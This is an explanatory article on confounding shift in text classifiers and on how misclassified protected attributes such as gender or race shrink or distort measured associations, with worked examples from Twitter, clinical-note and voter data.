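# Misclassified protected attributes and attenuation bias in classifiers trained on confounded data

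## Confounded training data and adjustment for an observed attribute

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to assign labels to new cases. If a protected attribute such as gender or ethnicity is associated with both the inputs and the label in those examples, the classifier can learn to rely on traces of the attribute instead of evidence about the label. A common remedy is to record the attribute for every training example and adjust for it statistically. These records contain errors because people misreport the attribute, researchers guess it from a first name, or programs predict it from a person's writing. Errors in a categorical variable are called misclassification, and they usually make the association between attribute and label look weaker than it is, an effect statisticians call attenuation bias. Adjusting for the weakened association leaves the classifier partly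 confounded.

To judge how much errors in a recorded attribute reduce the benefit of adjusting for it, one first needs to know what the adjustment achieves when the record is correct. The classifier is meant to predict the target label, y, from the features, x, such as the words a person uses. The true attribute, z, is a characteristic of the person, such as gender, and the recorded attribute, z′, is its value in the data, which may be wrong.

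A confounder is a variable linked to both the features and the target, which can create an association between them or distort an existing one. For example, age affects both how much people exercise and how healthy they are, so a comparison of exercisers with non-exercisers that ignores age will attribute some of the benefits of youth to exercise. Social scientists routinely guard against confounders, but people who build classifiers mostly have not. This is reasonable if the confounder relates to the target in the same way during use as it did during training, because relying on it then does not reduce accuracy and may improve it.

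Problems arise when the relation between the confounder and the target changes. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, define confounding shift as a change between training and use in p(y|z), the distribution of the target given the confounder. In their example, a classifier predicts from people's tweets whether they smoke. By an accident of data collection, 90% of the women and 50% of the men in the training data are smokers. Among the people the classifier is later used on, 10% of the women and 50% of the men smoke.

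Suppose that women and men are equally numerous, that half of all people use the word "bestie", that three quarters of those who use it are women, and that within each gender, using the word is unrelated to smoking. In the training data, the share of smokers among people who use the word is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80, against 0.60 among people who don't, so a classifier will give the word a positive weight. In use, the shares are 0.20 and 0.40, so that weight has the wrong sign. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, prove more generally that for features with no information of their own about the target, p(y|x) is the sum over z of p(y|z)p(z|x). The second factor, which describes how well the words predict the attribute, can stay constant while the first changes.

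Such changes arise naturally. Labels are expensive, so training sets are small, and a small sample can show an association that the wider population lacks. Associations also drift over time. Two datasets gathered for the same purpose can also differ in their associations. *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (2025) uses two collections of recorded speech. In one, 69% of the women and 62% of the men have the positive label, while in the other the figures are 32% and 41%. If a detector were trained on the first collection and used on the second, the association between gender and diagnosis would change sign between training and use.

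### Omitted-variable bias

The weight that "bestie" picks up is a case of omitted-variable bias, and a linear model with two variables is enough to derive it. Suppose the target follows the rule

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + ε

where ε is random error, and an analyst leaves z out. Since x and z go together, one can write z in terms of x:

z = δ₀ + δ₁x + τ

with τ for the part of z that x does not account for. Substituting the second line into the first gives

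y = (β₀ + β₂δ₀) + (β₁ + β₂δ₁)x + (ε + β₂τ)

A regression of y on x alone therefore estimates β₁ + β₂δ₁ instead of β₁. The bias, β₂δ₁, is the product of the confounder's association with the target (β₂) and its association with the feature (δ₁), so it is zero if either association is zero.

In the smoking example, with z = 1 for women, β₂ is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 in the training data. The word "bestie" has δ₁ = 0.5, because women make up 75% of those who use it and 25% of those who don't. The word's own effect β₁ is zero by assumption, so its entire weight of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 is bias. When the classifier is used, β₂ has changed to −0.4, but the trained weight still reflects the old value of 0.4.

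### Back-door adjustment

The remedy Landeiro and Culotta propose comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to estimate what would happen if somebody intervened. Judea Pearl's back-door formula reads

p(y|do(x)) = Σ p(y|x,z) p(z), summing over the values of z

where do(x) means that someone has set x to a value, as opposed to merely observing it. Compare the ordinary conditional probability, which is the sum of p(y|x,z)p(z|x). The only difference is in the last factor. Ordinary prediction lets the features update the guess about the attribute: this person writes "bestie", so she is probably a woman, so she probably smokes. The back-door formula gives every person the same mixture of attributes, whatever their words suggest.

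In 2016 Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, turned the formula into a procedure for training text classifiers:

1. Append two features to each training example, one standing for z = 0 and one for z = 1. Set the one that matches the person's attribute to a value v (1 by default) and the other to 0.
2. Fit a classifier of y on the enlarged set of features. This yields p(y|x,z). They use logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which charges the model for the sum of its squared weights.
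3. Compute p(z) as the share of training examples with each value of the attribute.
4. For a new person, compute the prediction once as if z were 0 and once as if it were 1, then average the two with the weights p(z).

The attribute has to be recorded only for the training data, so the classifier can later be used on people whose gender is unknown.

In the smoking example, the procedure predicts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 whether or not someone writes "bestie", as it should. The prediction is still too high, because only 30% of people in the new population smoke. Back-door adjustment stops the classifier from using the old association, but it doesn't estimate the new association or the new overall rate. Landeiro and Culotta hold the overall rate of the target fixed in their controlled experiments, so that any loss of accuracy comes from the changed association alone.

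Pearl's formula estimates causal effects, but Landeiro and Culotta use it to build a classifier whose accuracy holds up when p(y|z) changes. They disclaim a causal interpretation, remarking that it would be strange to assert that using a term causes a person to have a label. Their goal is more modest than causal estimation and easier to check, because a researcher can test the classifier on held-out data in which the association differs. A causal estimate from text rests on assumptions that no dataset can verify by itself. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) lists four general assumptions, including that all confounders are measured and that comparable cases exist across the values of the treatment. It adds two specific to text: the text must predate the treatment, and its numerical representation must preserve enough information to identify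 the effect.

Landeiro and Culotta do not aim for fairness in the sense of equal predictions across groups. They expect health status, for example, to vary with demographics, and they do not want to remove that variation from a classifier's predictions.

### Why one extra variable changes thousands of weights

Adding two features to a text classifier can have a large effect, even though the classifier may already have tens of thousands of word features. Landeiro and Culotta attribute this to undertraining, which Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum described in 2006. When a few features predict the target very well, a penalised model gives weaker, overlapping features smaller weights than they would otherwise have. The standard example is an early self-driving system trained on roads with a prominent ditch alongside. The ditch was such a good guide that the model relied mainly on it and drove badly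 where there was no ditch.

Back-door adjustment deliberately undertrains the weights of gendered words. The explicit gender feature is stronger than these words, so it absorbs the association between gender and the target and leaves them with smaller weights. Words that indicate the target for other reasons don't compete with the gender feature and keep most of their weight. At prediction time, the method averages over the gender feature, so that feature no longer distinguishes between people.

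The value v of the gender feature determines how much weight it takes from words that track gender. To contribute a given amount to the prediction, a feature with value 10 needs only a tenth of the weight that a feature with value 1 needs, and the L2 penalty on that weight is a hundredth as large. Suppose, as an idealised case, that twenty words each track gender perfectly and the model needs a total contribution of 1 from them. The L2 penalty is smallest when each word has a weight of 0.05. If an explicit gender feature with value v shares the contribution, the penalty is smallest when each word has a weight of 1/(20 + v²), which is about 0.048 when v = 1 and 0.008 when v = 10. Real words track gender only loosely, so a correct gender feature should take more weight from them than this, even at v = 1. But the example shows why increasing v matters when many words carry the same information.

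### Experiments with the attribute taken as given

The main test set contains 6,000 Twitter users from New York and Los Angeles, sampled in June 2015. The target is the user's city and the confounder is gender. Landeiro and Culotta balanced the set across all four combinations of city and gender, so the two are not associated in it, and they could introduce an association of any strength.

They did so by leaving people out, without changing anyone's label. Let b be the share of New Yorkers among the men. To get b = 0.3 in training and b = 0.9 in testing, they subsample each set until it has the required b, while keeping half of each set male and half of it from New York. This shrinks the dataset. Out of 100 users split evenly across the four combinations of city and gender, at most about 56 can be included in a sample with b = 0.9. Because both margins are fixed at one half, the correlation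 between city and gender is 2b − 1. The experiments vary b from 0.1 to 0.9, so the correlation ranges from −0.8 to 0.8 and can differ by up to 1.6 between training and testing. If it differs by more than 0.8, the association has reversed.

In the hard cases, where the gap was 0.6 or more in either direction, adjustment with v = 10 scored about 20 percentage points higher than plain logistic regression and about 15 higher than adjustment with v = 1. The only other method that did as well was discarding training examples until all four combinations of target and attribute were equally common. When there was no gap, adjustment with v = 10 lowered the score by about 2 points, because gendered words are then useful evidence about the city and the adjusted classifier ignores them. Landeiro and Culotta report one setting in which accuracy rose from 60% to 81%.

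Giving up two points of accuracy to guard against a loss of twenty is worthwhile if a large shift is at all likely. In a second controlled experiment, the target was the sentiment of IMDb film reviews and the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. Adjustment was again the most robust method under shift, but the differences were smaller because only about 18% of the films were horror films, which limited the confounder's effect. Discarding examples to balance the groups did about ten points worse than the other methods because the skewed data left so few examples to train on. Across both datasets, adjustment with v = 10 beat plain logistic regression at 19 values of the gap, lost at 8 and tied at 5. The losses occurred where the training and test data were similar.

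The fitted weights support the undertraining explanation. With b = 0.9 in the training data, Landeiro and Culotta compared the ten words most indicative of the city (such as "freeway", "dodgers" and "brooklyn") with the ten most indicative of gender (such as "bff", "leggings" and "makeup"). Adjustment reduced the city-word weights slightly and the gender-word weights almost to zero. The gender-word weights fell further with v = 10 than with v = 1.

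They also counted words that show Simpson's paradox, where a word's weight has one sign in the full data and the opposite sign when the model is fit to men and women separately. Under plain logistic regression, the share of such words among some 22,000 rose quickly as the bias became extreme, but under adjustment with v = 10 it stayed roughly level. Adjustment therefore also corrects some words that do predict the city but whose weights had the wrong sign because of the confounder.

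Under a large shift, accuracy was low and flat for values of v below 0.1, then rose by about 15 points and levelled off from v = 10. Landeiro and Culotta suggest choosing v automatically, by creating many pairs of training and validation sets with different injected biases and scoring each candidate value on all of them. The chosen value is the one with the highest mean score minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The user sets the multiplier according to how much average accuracy they are prepared to give up for stability.

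Experimenters can make injected shifts as large as they like, but large shifts also occur naturally. One of Landeiro and Culotta's two examples comes from the Canadian Parliament, where the task is to tell Liberals from Conservatives by their speeches and the confounder is whether the speaker's party governs. The government changed hands between the 36th and 39th Parliaments, which reversed a perfect correlation between party and governing status. Balancing the groups by discarding data worked best with only five examples from the new parliament, but adjustment did better once 58 were available.

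The other example has a milder shift and is probably more typical. The task was to predict the party of members of the US Congress from 977,000 tweets, with the topic (healthcare or anything else) as the confounder. The classifiers were trained on four-week periods from late 2013 and tested on tweets from January 2014 to August 2016. The association between party and topic varied naturally, and the gap between training and testing ranged from −0.1 to 0.4. This lowered the F1 score of plain logistic regression from 0.785 to 0.64 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1). At the largest gap, the adjusted classifier scored about 8 points higher.

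Adjustment can also reduce performance. Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative, with two confounders: the reviewer's gender and whether the business sold food or drink. Adjusting for the type of business raised F1 by up to 20% relative to logistic regression when the association between business type and sentiment shifted. But the adjusted classifier did slightly worse than the unadjusted one when the association between gender and sentiment shifted.

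The product β₂δ₁ explains why. Men and women write similar Yelp reviews, and a classifier that Landeiro and Culotta trained to predict the reviewer's gender from the text reached an F1 of only 0.64. With δ₁ close to zero, there was little bias to remove, however strongly gender was associated with sentiment in the sample, and the added gender features gave the model something to overfit. Training a classifier to predict the attribute from the features is an easy way to check beforehand whether they reveal it.

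### Clinical notes and fine-tuned networks

Most later work on the method concerns hospitals. Pooling clinical notes from several institutions gives researchers more data, but the institutions differ in writing style and in how often their notes show the condition of interest, so the source of a note acts as a confounder. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, call this confounding by provenance. An institution is not a protected attribute, but the algebra is the same. These studies also have an advantage over the Twitter experiments, because the source of a clinical note is very unlikely to be mislabeled.

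Ding and colleagues used a corpus of 4,405 social-history passages to predict whether a passage documents drug abuse. Drug abuse is documented in 41.1% of the passages from the University of Washington and 19.8% of those from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The difference probably has more to do with how each site's notes were chosen than with the patients. They trained on samples in which the two sites' rates were 50% and 20%, then varied the ratio between the rates in the test data.

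With words as features, the adjusted classifier's area under the precision-recall curve (a score with a maximum of 1) stayed between 0.90 and 0.94, while the unadjusted one ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. The adjusted classifier scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher at one end of the range and 0.01 to 0.02 lower at the other, where positive notes came even more disproportionately from Washington than they had in training. The original association was stronger there, which helps a classifier that relies on the source. Adjustment protects against an association that weakens or reverses, but it slightly lowers performance when the association strengthens.

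Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) followed up in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* by asking whether large pretrained language models make the adjustment unnecessary. They computed a vector for each text with Sentence-BERT (a small model for comparing sentences) and with three sizes of Llama 2, then ran logistic regression on the vectors. They measured robustness as the slope of performance against the logarithm of the ratio in the test data, so a slope of zero means that the shift makes no difference. The table gives the slopes at intermediate rates of the target, 48% for the clinical notes and 44% for a second corpus, of hate speech from two sources.

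| Representation of the text | Clinical notes, unadjusted | Clinical notes, adjusted | Hate speech, unadjusted | Hate speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of words | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 7B | −0.024 | 0.001 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, 13B | −0.022 | 0.003 | −0.038 | −0.015 |
| Llama 2, 70B | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

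Without adjustment, performance was hardly steadier with the language models' vectors than with simple word features, and model size made no visible difference. Adjustment reduced every slope, but on hate speech it removed nearly all of the slope for word features and only about half for the largest Llama model. However, the steadier word features also performed worse, scoring well below the language-model vectors on hate speech.

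All of these results come from logistic regression on fixed features. The evidence is less favourable when practitioners fine-tune a whole neural network, as they often do. Tan and colleagues built a toolkit that injects shifts of this kind into six text datasets and implements nineteen training methods, which they tested by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model. They trained with the target about four times as common in one group as in the other, then tested with the association reversed. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of target and attribute that the classifier handles worst.

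Ordinary training did badly. On the dataset with patients' sex as the attribute and death in hospital as the target, its worst-group accuracy was 0.28. Balancing the training data by discarding examples raised this to 0.51. Both discarding examples and repeating those from the rarer combinations of attribute and target beat most of the elaborate methods on most datasets. Worst-group accuracy on data like the training data was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy after the shift, which is a problem for anyone who relies on ordinary validation.

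Tan and colleagues left back-door adjustment out of the main comparison because, they say, its inventors did not intend it for networks fine-tuned end-to-end. They do report its scores on five datasets, where it did worse than ordinary training on three and better on two. On the sex and mortality data it scored 0.39, against 0.28 for ordinary training. On the drug-abuse notes, the same corpus on which it had made logistic regression more stable, it scored 0.52 against 0.83.

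The comparison is somewhat uneven, because ordinary training used settings chosen by a search, while back-door adjustment used the defaults. Those defaults also set weight decay, the usual substitute for an L2 penalty in a neural network, to zero. Undertraining works because a penalty makes the weights compete. Without that penalty, and with the network changing its own features as it trains, there is little reason to expect an added attribute feature to reduce the weights on the others. This may explain part of the failure. In any case, the good results of 2016 and 2018 came from penalised linear models and cannot be assumed to carry over to a fine-tuned network.

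### Where the recorded attribute comes from

Back-door adjustment and balancing the groups both require a value of z for every training example. That value is known when z is the hospital site that produced a note, but when z is gender or ethnicity, the researcher usually has only z′.

Self-report is the most direct source, but few people disclose the attribute in a form researchers can collect. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) cites a study that collected training data on ethnicity by searching for social-media users who state their ethnicity in their profiles. This method labels only users who disclose their ethnicity, and they may differ from those who don't.

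First names cover more people, and they supplied the gender labels in the Twitter experiments, so even the "clean" results above use guessed labels. Landeiro and Culotta took the 100 most common men's names and 220 most common women's names from US census data, removed names that appeared on both lists, and compared the rest with the first word in each user's name field. They chose these numbers so that about half of the collected tweets would come from women. The method misses everyone with a rarer name and mislabels anyone whose display name is on the other gender's list. The Yelp reviewers' genders also came from census names, so some of the difficulty in predicting gender from reviews could be due to label errors.

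The third source is prediction from text. A researcher finds or builds a separate dataset in which the attribute is known, trains a preliminary classifier on it, and applies that classifier to the main training data to fill in z′. Landeiro and Culotta recommend keeping the two datasets separate because some people's attributes are much easier to establish than others'. The approach works for any attribute that is reflected in language, and it gives a probability with each guess. Some of the guesses will be wrong, however, so if the researcher substitutes z′ for z and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged, the measured association between y and z′ will tend to understate the one between y and z.

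## How labelling errors shrink a measured association

Statisticians first worked out this attenuation bias for continuous measurements. The derivation is easier in that case, and it shows which step changes when the variable is a category.

### Noise in a continuous measurement

Suppose that a health score y depends on a person's age z through y = β₀ + β₁z + ε, and that a researcher has only a noisy record of age, z* = z + u. The error u has mean zero and is unrelated to both z and ε. Statisticians call this classical measurement error. The slope in a regression of y on z* is the covariance of y and z* divided by the variance of z*. Since the noise does not covary with y, the numerator is β₁var(z), just as it would be with the true ages. But the noise adds to the denominator, so the regression estimates

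β₁ × var(z) / (var(z) + var(u))

The fraction of the true association that remains is the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in the record that comes from real differences between people. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) calls it the attenuation factor and writes it as λ. If true ages have a standard deviation of 10 years and the errors have one of 5 years, λ is 100/125 = 0.8, and a true decline of 0.50 points per year is measured as 0.40. This happens because the people with the highest recorded ages include many whose age the record overstates. Their true ages, and therefore their health, are closer to the average than their recorded ages imply.

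Noise in the outcome does not shrink the slope. If the researcher has the true ages but a noisy health score, the variance of age and its covariance with the score stay the same. The points scatter more widely around the line, so the slope is less precise but still right on average.

The correlation, however, falls in both cases, because its denominator contains the standard deviations of both variables. In 1904, Charles Spearman showed how to correct for this in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things*. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the observed correlation as the true correlation multiplied, for each variable, by the ratio of the true standard deviation to the observed one. If only one variable contains errors, the factor is √λ. A reliability ratio of 0.8 therefore reduces the slope by 20% and the correlation by about 11%.

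Attenuation can be large when a program produces the measurements. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) reanalysed a study of speeches in the German Parliament. The original study used a topic model to score how closely each speech resembled women's speeches, and found that speeches with higher scores drew fewer reactions. Correcting for errors in the scores made most of the estimated effects 50–100% larger. If the correction removed only attenuation, the original scores had a reliability ratio between a half and two thirds.

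### Errors in a binary attribute

Let z be true gender, coded 1 for women and 0 for men, and let z′ be recorded gender. Errors in recorded gender cannot be classical noise, because their direction depends on the true value. The error z′ − z is either 0 or −1 for women and either 0 or 1 for men, so it is negatively correlated with z. *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018) gives the covariance as −(m₀ + m₁)p(1 − p), where p is the share of women, m₀ the share of men recorded as women and m₁ the share of women recorded as men. As long as both genders are present, the covariance is zero only if there are no errors.

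*Bounding the effects of measurement error in regressions involving dichotomous variables* (1988) adds that the error is necessarily also correlated with other variables that are correlated with the true attribute. Errors in a recorded confounder are therefore correlated with the features and the target, even if labels flip completely at random.

Epidemiologists describe such errors using sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of true members of a group who are recorded as members, which is 1 − m₁ here. Specificity, Sp, is the share of true non-members who are recorded as non-members, or 1 − m₀. The quantity Se + Sp − 1 measures how informative the record is about true membership. It is 1 for a perfect record and 0 for one that assigns everyone to the group at random with the same fixed probability.

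The derivations below also require the errors to be nondifferential, meaning that, given the true attribute, the recorded attribute is independent of the other variables. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) calls this a typical assumption about mismeasured confounders. The assumption holds if 20% of women are recorded as men whether or not they smoke. If the share is higher among smokers, the error is differential and the results below do not apply.

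### How much each measure of association shrinks

Covariance is the simplest to work out. The average value of z′ is Se among women and 1 − Sp among men, which one can write as

E[z′|z] = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)z

With nondifferential error, knowing the target as well would not change this average. Any covariance between y and z′ must therefore come through z, so

cov(y, z′) = (Se + Sp − 1) × cov(y, z)

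Researchers more often compare the rate of the target in two groups. Let r₁ be the rate among women and r₀ the rate among men. What matters now is who ends up in each recorded group. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of recorded members who truly belong to the group, and the negative predictive value, NPV, is the share of recorded non-members who truly don't. The people recorded as women are a mixture, with a rate of PPV × r₁ + (1 − PPV) × r₀. The rate among those recorded as men is (1 − NPV) × r₁ + NPV × r₀. Subtracting gives

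observed rate difference = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (r₁ − r₀)

The factor for the correlation follows from these two results. A difference in rates is also a regression slope, so it equals the covariance divided by the variance of the attribute. This means that PPV + NPV − 1 equals (Se + Sp − 1) × var(z)/var(z′). To get a correlation, one divides the covariance by standard deviations instead, so its factor is Se + Sp − 1 times the ratio of the standard deviations of z and z′. If the record is better than chance, this is the geometric mean of the factors for the covariance and the rate difference:

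observed correlation = √[(Se + Sp − 1)(PPV + NPV − 1)] × true correlation

The square root is also the correlation between z and z′, which cannot exceed 1. Nondifferential errors in a binary attribute therefore never strengthen its correlation with the target. If Se + Sp is below 1, the record is worse than chance and the measured association has the wrong sign. This is unlikely unless someone has swapped the codes for the two groups.

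Errors in a binary target shrink the rate difference in the same way, multiplying it by the target's own Se + Sp − 1. The rule that noise in the outcome leaves the slope unbiased therefore does not hold for a label such as smoker or non-smoker. The examples here assume that the target is correct.

The three measures can shrink by very different amounts, so any statement of how much an association has shrunk must specify the measure. Suppose that a group makes up 5% of users, 30% of its members state their membership in their profiles, and nobody else claims it. If a researcher counts everyone who says nothing as a non-member, Se is 0.3 and Sp is 1. All the recorded members are genuine, and only about 3.6% of the recorded non-members are members the researcher missed, so the rate difference keeps 96% of its size. The correlation keeps 54% and the covariance only 30%.

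The standard references for the binary case come from econometrics. Aigner (1973), in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*, showed the attenuation for a misclassified binary regressor and proposed an estimator that removes it. Bollinger (1996), in *Bounding mean regressions when a binary regressor is mismeasured*, derived bounds on the true coefficient. Landeiro and Culotta instead cite Andrew Chesher's *The Effect of Measurement Error* (1991), which approximates how an error with a small variance changes the observed distributions, without assuming an exact shape for the error. *Measurement Error without Exclusion* (2018) lists Chesher's paper among the general results that assume nondifferential error. Aigner's analysis fits the problem better than an approximation for small errors because a wrong gender label is always off by a full unit.

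### A balanced example

Suppose a group of 1,000 people is half women and half men, and that 90% of the women and 10% of the men smoke. The records list the wrong gender for 20% of the women and 20% of the men, and these error rates are the same for smokers and non-smokers.

| | True women | True men | Smokers | Smoking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as women | 400 | 100 | 360 + 10 = 370 | 74% |
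| Recorded as men | 100 | 400 | 90 + 40 = 130 | 26% |

Since the recorded groups are as large as the true ones, sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values are all 0.8, and all three factors are 0.6. The rate difference therefore falls from 80 percentage points to 48, and the correlation from 0.80 to 0.48.

The classical formula predicts a smaller loss. The variance of z is 0.25 and the variance of the error is 0.2, so λ is about 0.56 and the correlation would fall only to 0.60. Classical noise would raise the variance of the record to 0.45, but the variance of a binary record cannot exceed 0.25. Any method that inverts the classical formula to recover the true correlation would therefore correct too little here.

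The log odds ratio, which is the weight that logistic regression without a penalty gives to a single binary feature, shrinks even more. The odds of smoking are 9 to 1 for women and 1 to 9 for men, so the true odds ratio is 81 and its logarithm is 4.39. In the recorded data, the odds ratio is 8.1 and its logarithm is 2.09. The log odds ratio keeps 48% of its size, compared with 60% for the rate difference.

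The extra loss arises because log odds change quickly near 0% and 100%, and mixing the groups pulls both rates away from those extremes. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, the recorded ones would be 56% and 44%. The log odds ratio would then shrink to 59% of its true size, and the rate difference to 60%. So strong associations, which cause the most trouble when they change, lose the most on the log odds scale that logistic regression uses.

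Collecting more data does not correct the shrinkage. With 1,000 people, a 95% confidence interval for the rate difference runs from about 0.43 to 0.53, which excludes the true value of 0.80. With 100,000 people and the same error rates, it would run from about 0.475 to 0.485. The larger sample reduces the random error, but the estimate still centres on 0.48 instead of 0.80. In his textbook, Yule makes the same point about the gap between observed and true correlations, which "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen".

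### Why small groups lose the most

Now suppose the group makes up 5% of the population and the record is better than before, with Se = Sp = 0.9. Of 1,000 people, 50 are members and 950 are not. The record correctly identifies 45 of the members but also lists 95 non-members as members. Only 45 of the 140 people recorded as members belong to the group, so the PPV is 0.32. The NPV is 0.99, because only 5 of the 860 people recorded as non-members are members.

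The rate difference shrinks to 0.32 + 0.99 − 1, or about 32%, of its original size, and the correlation shrinks to √(0.8 × 0.32), or about 50%. If the target rates are again 90% and 10%, the recorded rates are about 36% and 10%, and the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The association shrinks more than in the balanced example, even though this record is correct for 90% of people rather than 80%.

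With both error rates held at 10%, the loss depends only on the size of the group:

| Group's share of the population | PPV | Share of the rate difference that remains | Share of the correlation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 0.69 | 67% | 73% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 49% | 62% |
| 5% | 0.32 | 32% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% | 26% |

When a group is small, far more people can be wrongly included in it than wrongly left out, so specificity matters far more than sensitivity. In the 5% example, identifying every true member (Se = 1) would raise the surviving share of the rate difference only from 32% to 34%, while raising specificity from 0.9 to 0.99 would bring it to 82%. If the aim is to preserve the difference in rates, a researcher who can tune the program that guesses the attribute should therefore reduce false positives first.

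PPV also depends on the group's share of the population. A program with Se = Sp = 0.9 has a PPV of 0.90 in a sample that is half members, but only 0.32 in a population with 5% members. Sensitivity and specificity can carry over from one population to another if the program works equally well on the new people, but the predictive values have to be recalculated for the new group share.

Error rates also differ greatly between variables in the same records. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (Shaw and Shepherd, 2026) describes health records for 10,335 mothers and their children. A research nurse checked the records of 996 pairs against their full charts. Sex was wrong in 0.4% of the checked records and insurance status in 25%. Childhood asthma was wrong in 10.4%, with a PPV of 0.57 and an NPV of 0.97. If those errors were nondifferential, a comparison of children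 with and without recorded asthma would show 54% of the true difference. The nurse checked the most informative records rather than a simple random sample, so the figures for the whole dataset may differ somewhat.

### More than two groups

When an attribute has several categories, the average for each recorded group is still a mixture, but the people wrongly included can come from any of the other groups. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured the effect using data on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file contains self-reported race. They also recorded each voter's most probable race as predicted by BIFSG. This method combines the racial make-up of people with the same first name, people with the same surname and people living in the same area. The outcome was the average monthly car insurance quote for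 a standard driver of the voter's age and gender in the same ZIP code.

To isolate the effect of mixing, they assigned each voter the average premium of their self-reported group and then compared the predicted groups using these values. The table shows the gaps relative to white voters, in dollars a month.

| Group | Share of voters | PPV | Gap by self-reported race | Gap after mixing | Share that remains |
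|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.7% | 67% | 2.04 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Black | 23.4% | 74% | 2.66 | 1.71 | 64% |
| Hispanic | 5.1% | 74% | 3.55 | 2.52 | 71% |
| Others | 3.0% | 20% | 2.53 | 1.33 | 53% |

Every gap shrank, but the gap for Asian voters, the smallest group, shrank the least. The program wrongly assigned only about 0.5% of other voters to the Asian group, and few of those were white. When error rates are equal, a small group's gap shrinks more than a large group's, but a program that rarely assigns outsiders to the small group can avoid much of this extra shrinkage.

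The "Others" category kept about half of its gap even though only a fifth of its recorded members belonged there. About 45% of the recorded members were Asian, Black or Hispanic voters, whose average premiums are also above those of white voters, so including them kept the category's average high. The two-group formula would be misleading here because it treats all non-members alike.

Some of the shrinkage came from errors in the comparison group. The program recorded 140,072 Black voters as white, along with smaller numbers from the other groups. Including these voters raised the average premium among recorded white voters by about 37 cents, which narrowed the gap for every minority group, even those whose members the program usually identified correctly.

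Xin and colleagues prove that misclassification cannot increase the overall spread of the group averages if it moves equal numbers of people in both directions between any two groups. This condition holds only roughly in their data. They describe the flows between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced, but the program recorded 140,072 Black voters as white and only 82,036 white voters as Black.

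Even if these assumptions held exactly, labelling errors could widen the gap between two groups when at least one of them has a true average between the lowest and the highest. The widest gap cannot grow, because each recorded average is a weighted average of the true ones and must lie within their range. If the program had recorded many Hispanic voters as Asian, for example, the Asian group's average could have moved further from the white average.

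## When labelling errors depend on the target

Nondifferential labelling errors cannot strengthen the correlation between a binary attribute and the target, but differential errors can. Errors are differential when the chance of a wrong label among people with the same true attribute depends on another variable, most importantly here the target. Unequal error rates between women and men do not by themselves make the errors differential. For example, if the target is smoking, a program that mislabels 20% of women and 5% of men still makes nondifferential errors as long as each rate is the same for smokers and non-smokers.

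### A correlation produced entirely by errors

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people, with 250 in each combination of gender and target y. Half of the women and half of the men have y = 1, so gender and target are unrelated. Among people with y = 1, the dataset lists 30% of the men as women and 10% of the women as men. Among people with y = 0, it lists 10% of the men as women and 30% of the women as men.

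| | Women recorded as women | Men recorded as women | All recorded as women | All recorded as men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 225 | 75 | 300 | 200 |
| y = 0 | 175 | 25 | 200 | 300 |

Of the people recorded as women, 60% have y = 1, compared with 40% of those recorded as men. The recorded correlation is 0.2, although the true one is zero. Over the whole sample, the record is wrong for 20% of the women and 20% of the men. These are the same error rates as in the balanced smoking example, where the errors reduced the correlation from 0.80 to 0.48. A researcher therefore cannot tell from overall error rates alone whether the errors have weakened a real correlation or created a false one.

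The algebra is short. With m₀ again the share of men recorded as women and m₁ the share of women recorded as men, the share of people recorded as women is m₀ + (1 − m₀ − m₁) times the true share of women. This holds separately for each value of the target, with that value's own error rates. In the example, 1 − m₀ − m₁ is 0.6 for both values, but m₀ is 0.3 when y = 1 and 0.1 when y = 0. Subtracting one line from the other, and keeping both gender and target evenly split, gives

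recorded correlation = 0.6 × true correlation + 0.2

The factor of 0.6 is the familiar shrinkage. The errors also add a constant of 0.2, whatever the true correlation is.

| True correlation | Recorded, same error rates for both target values | Recorded, error rates as in the example |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| −0.2 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
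| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The errors make a weak positive association look stronger and a weak negative one look positive, while a correlation of 0.5 happens to stay the same. Swapping the error rates for y = 1 and y = 0 would make the constant −0.2, and a positive association would then look weaker or even negative.

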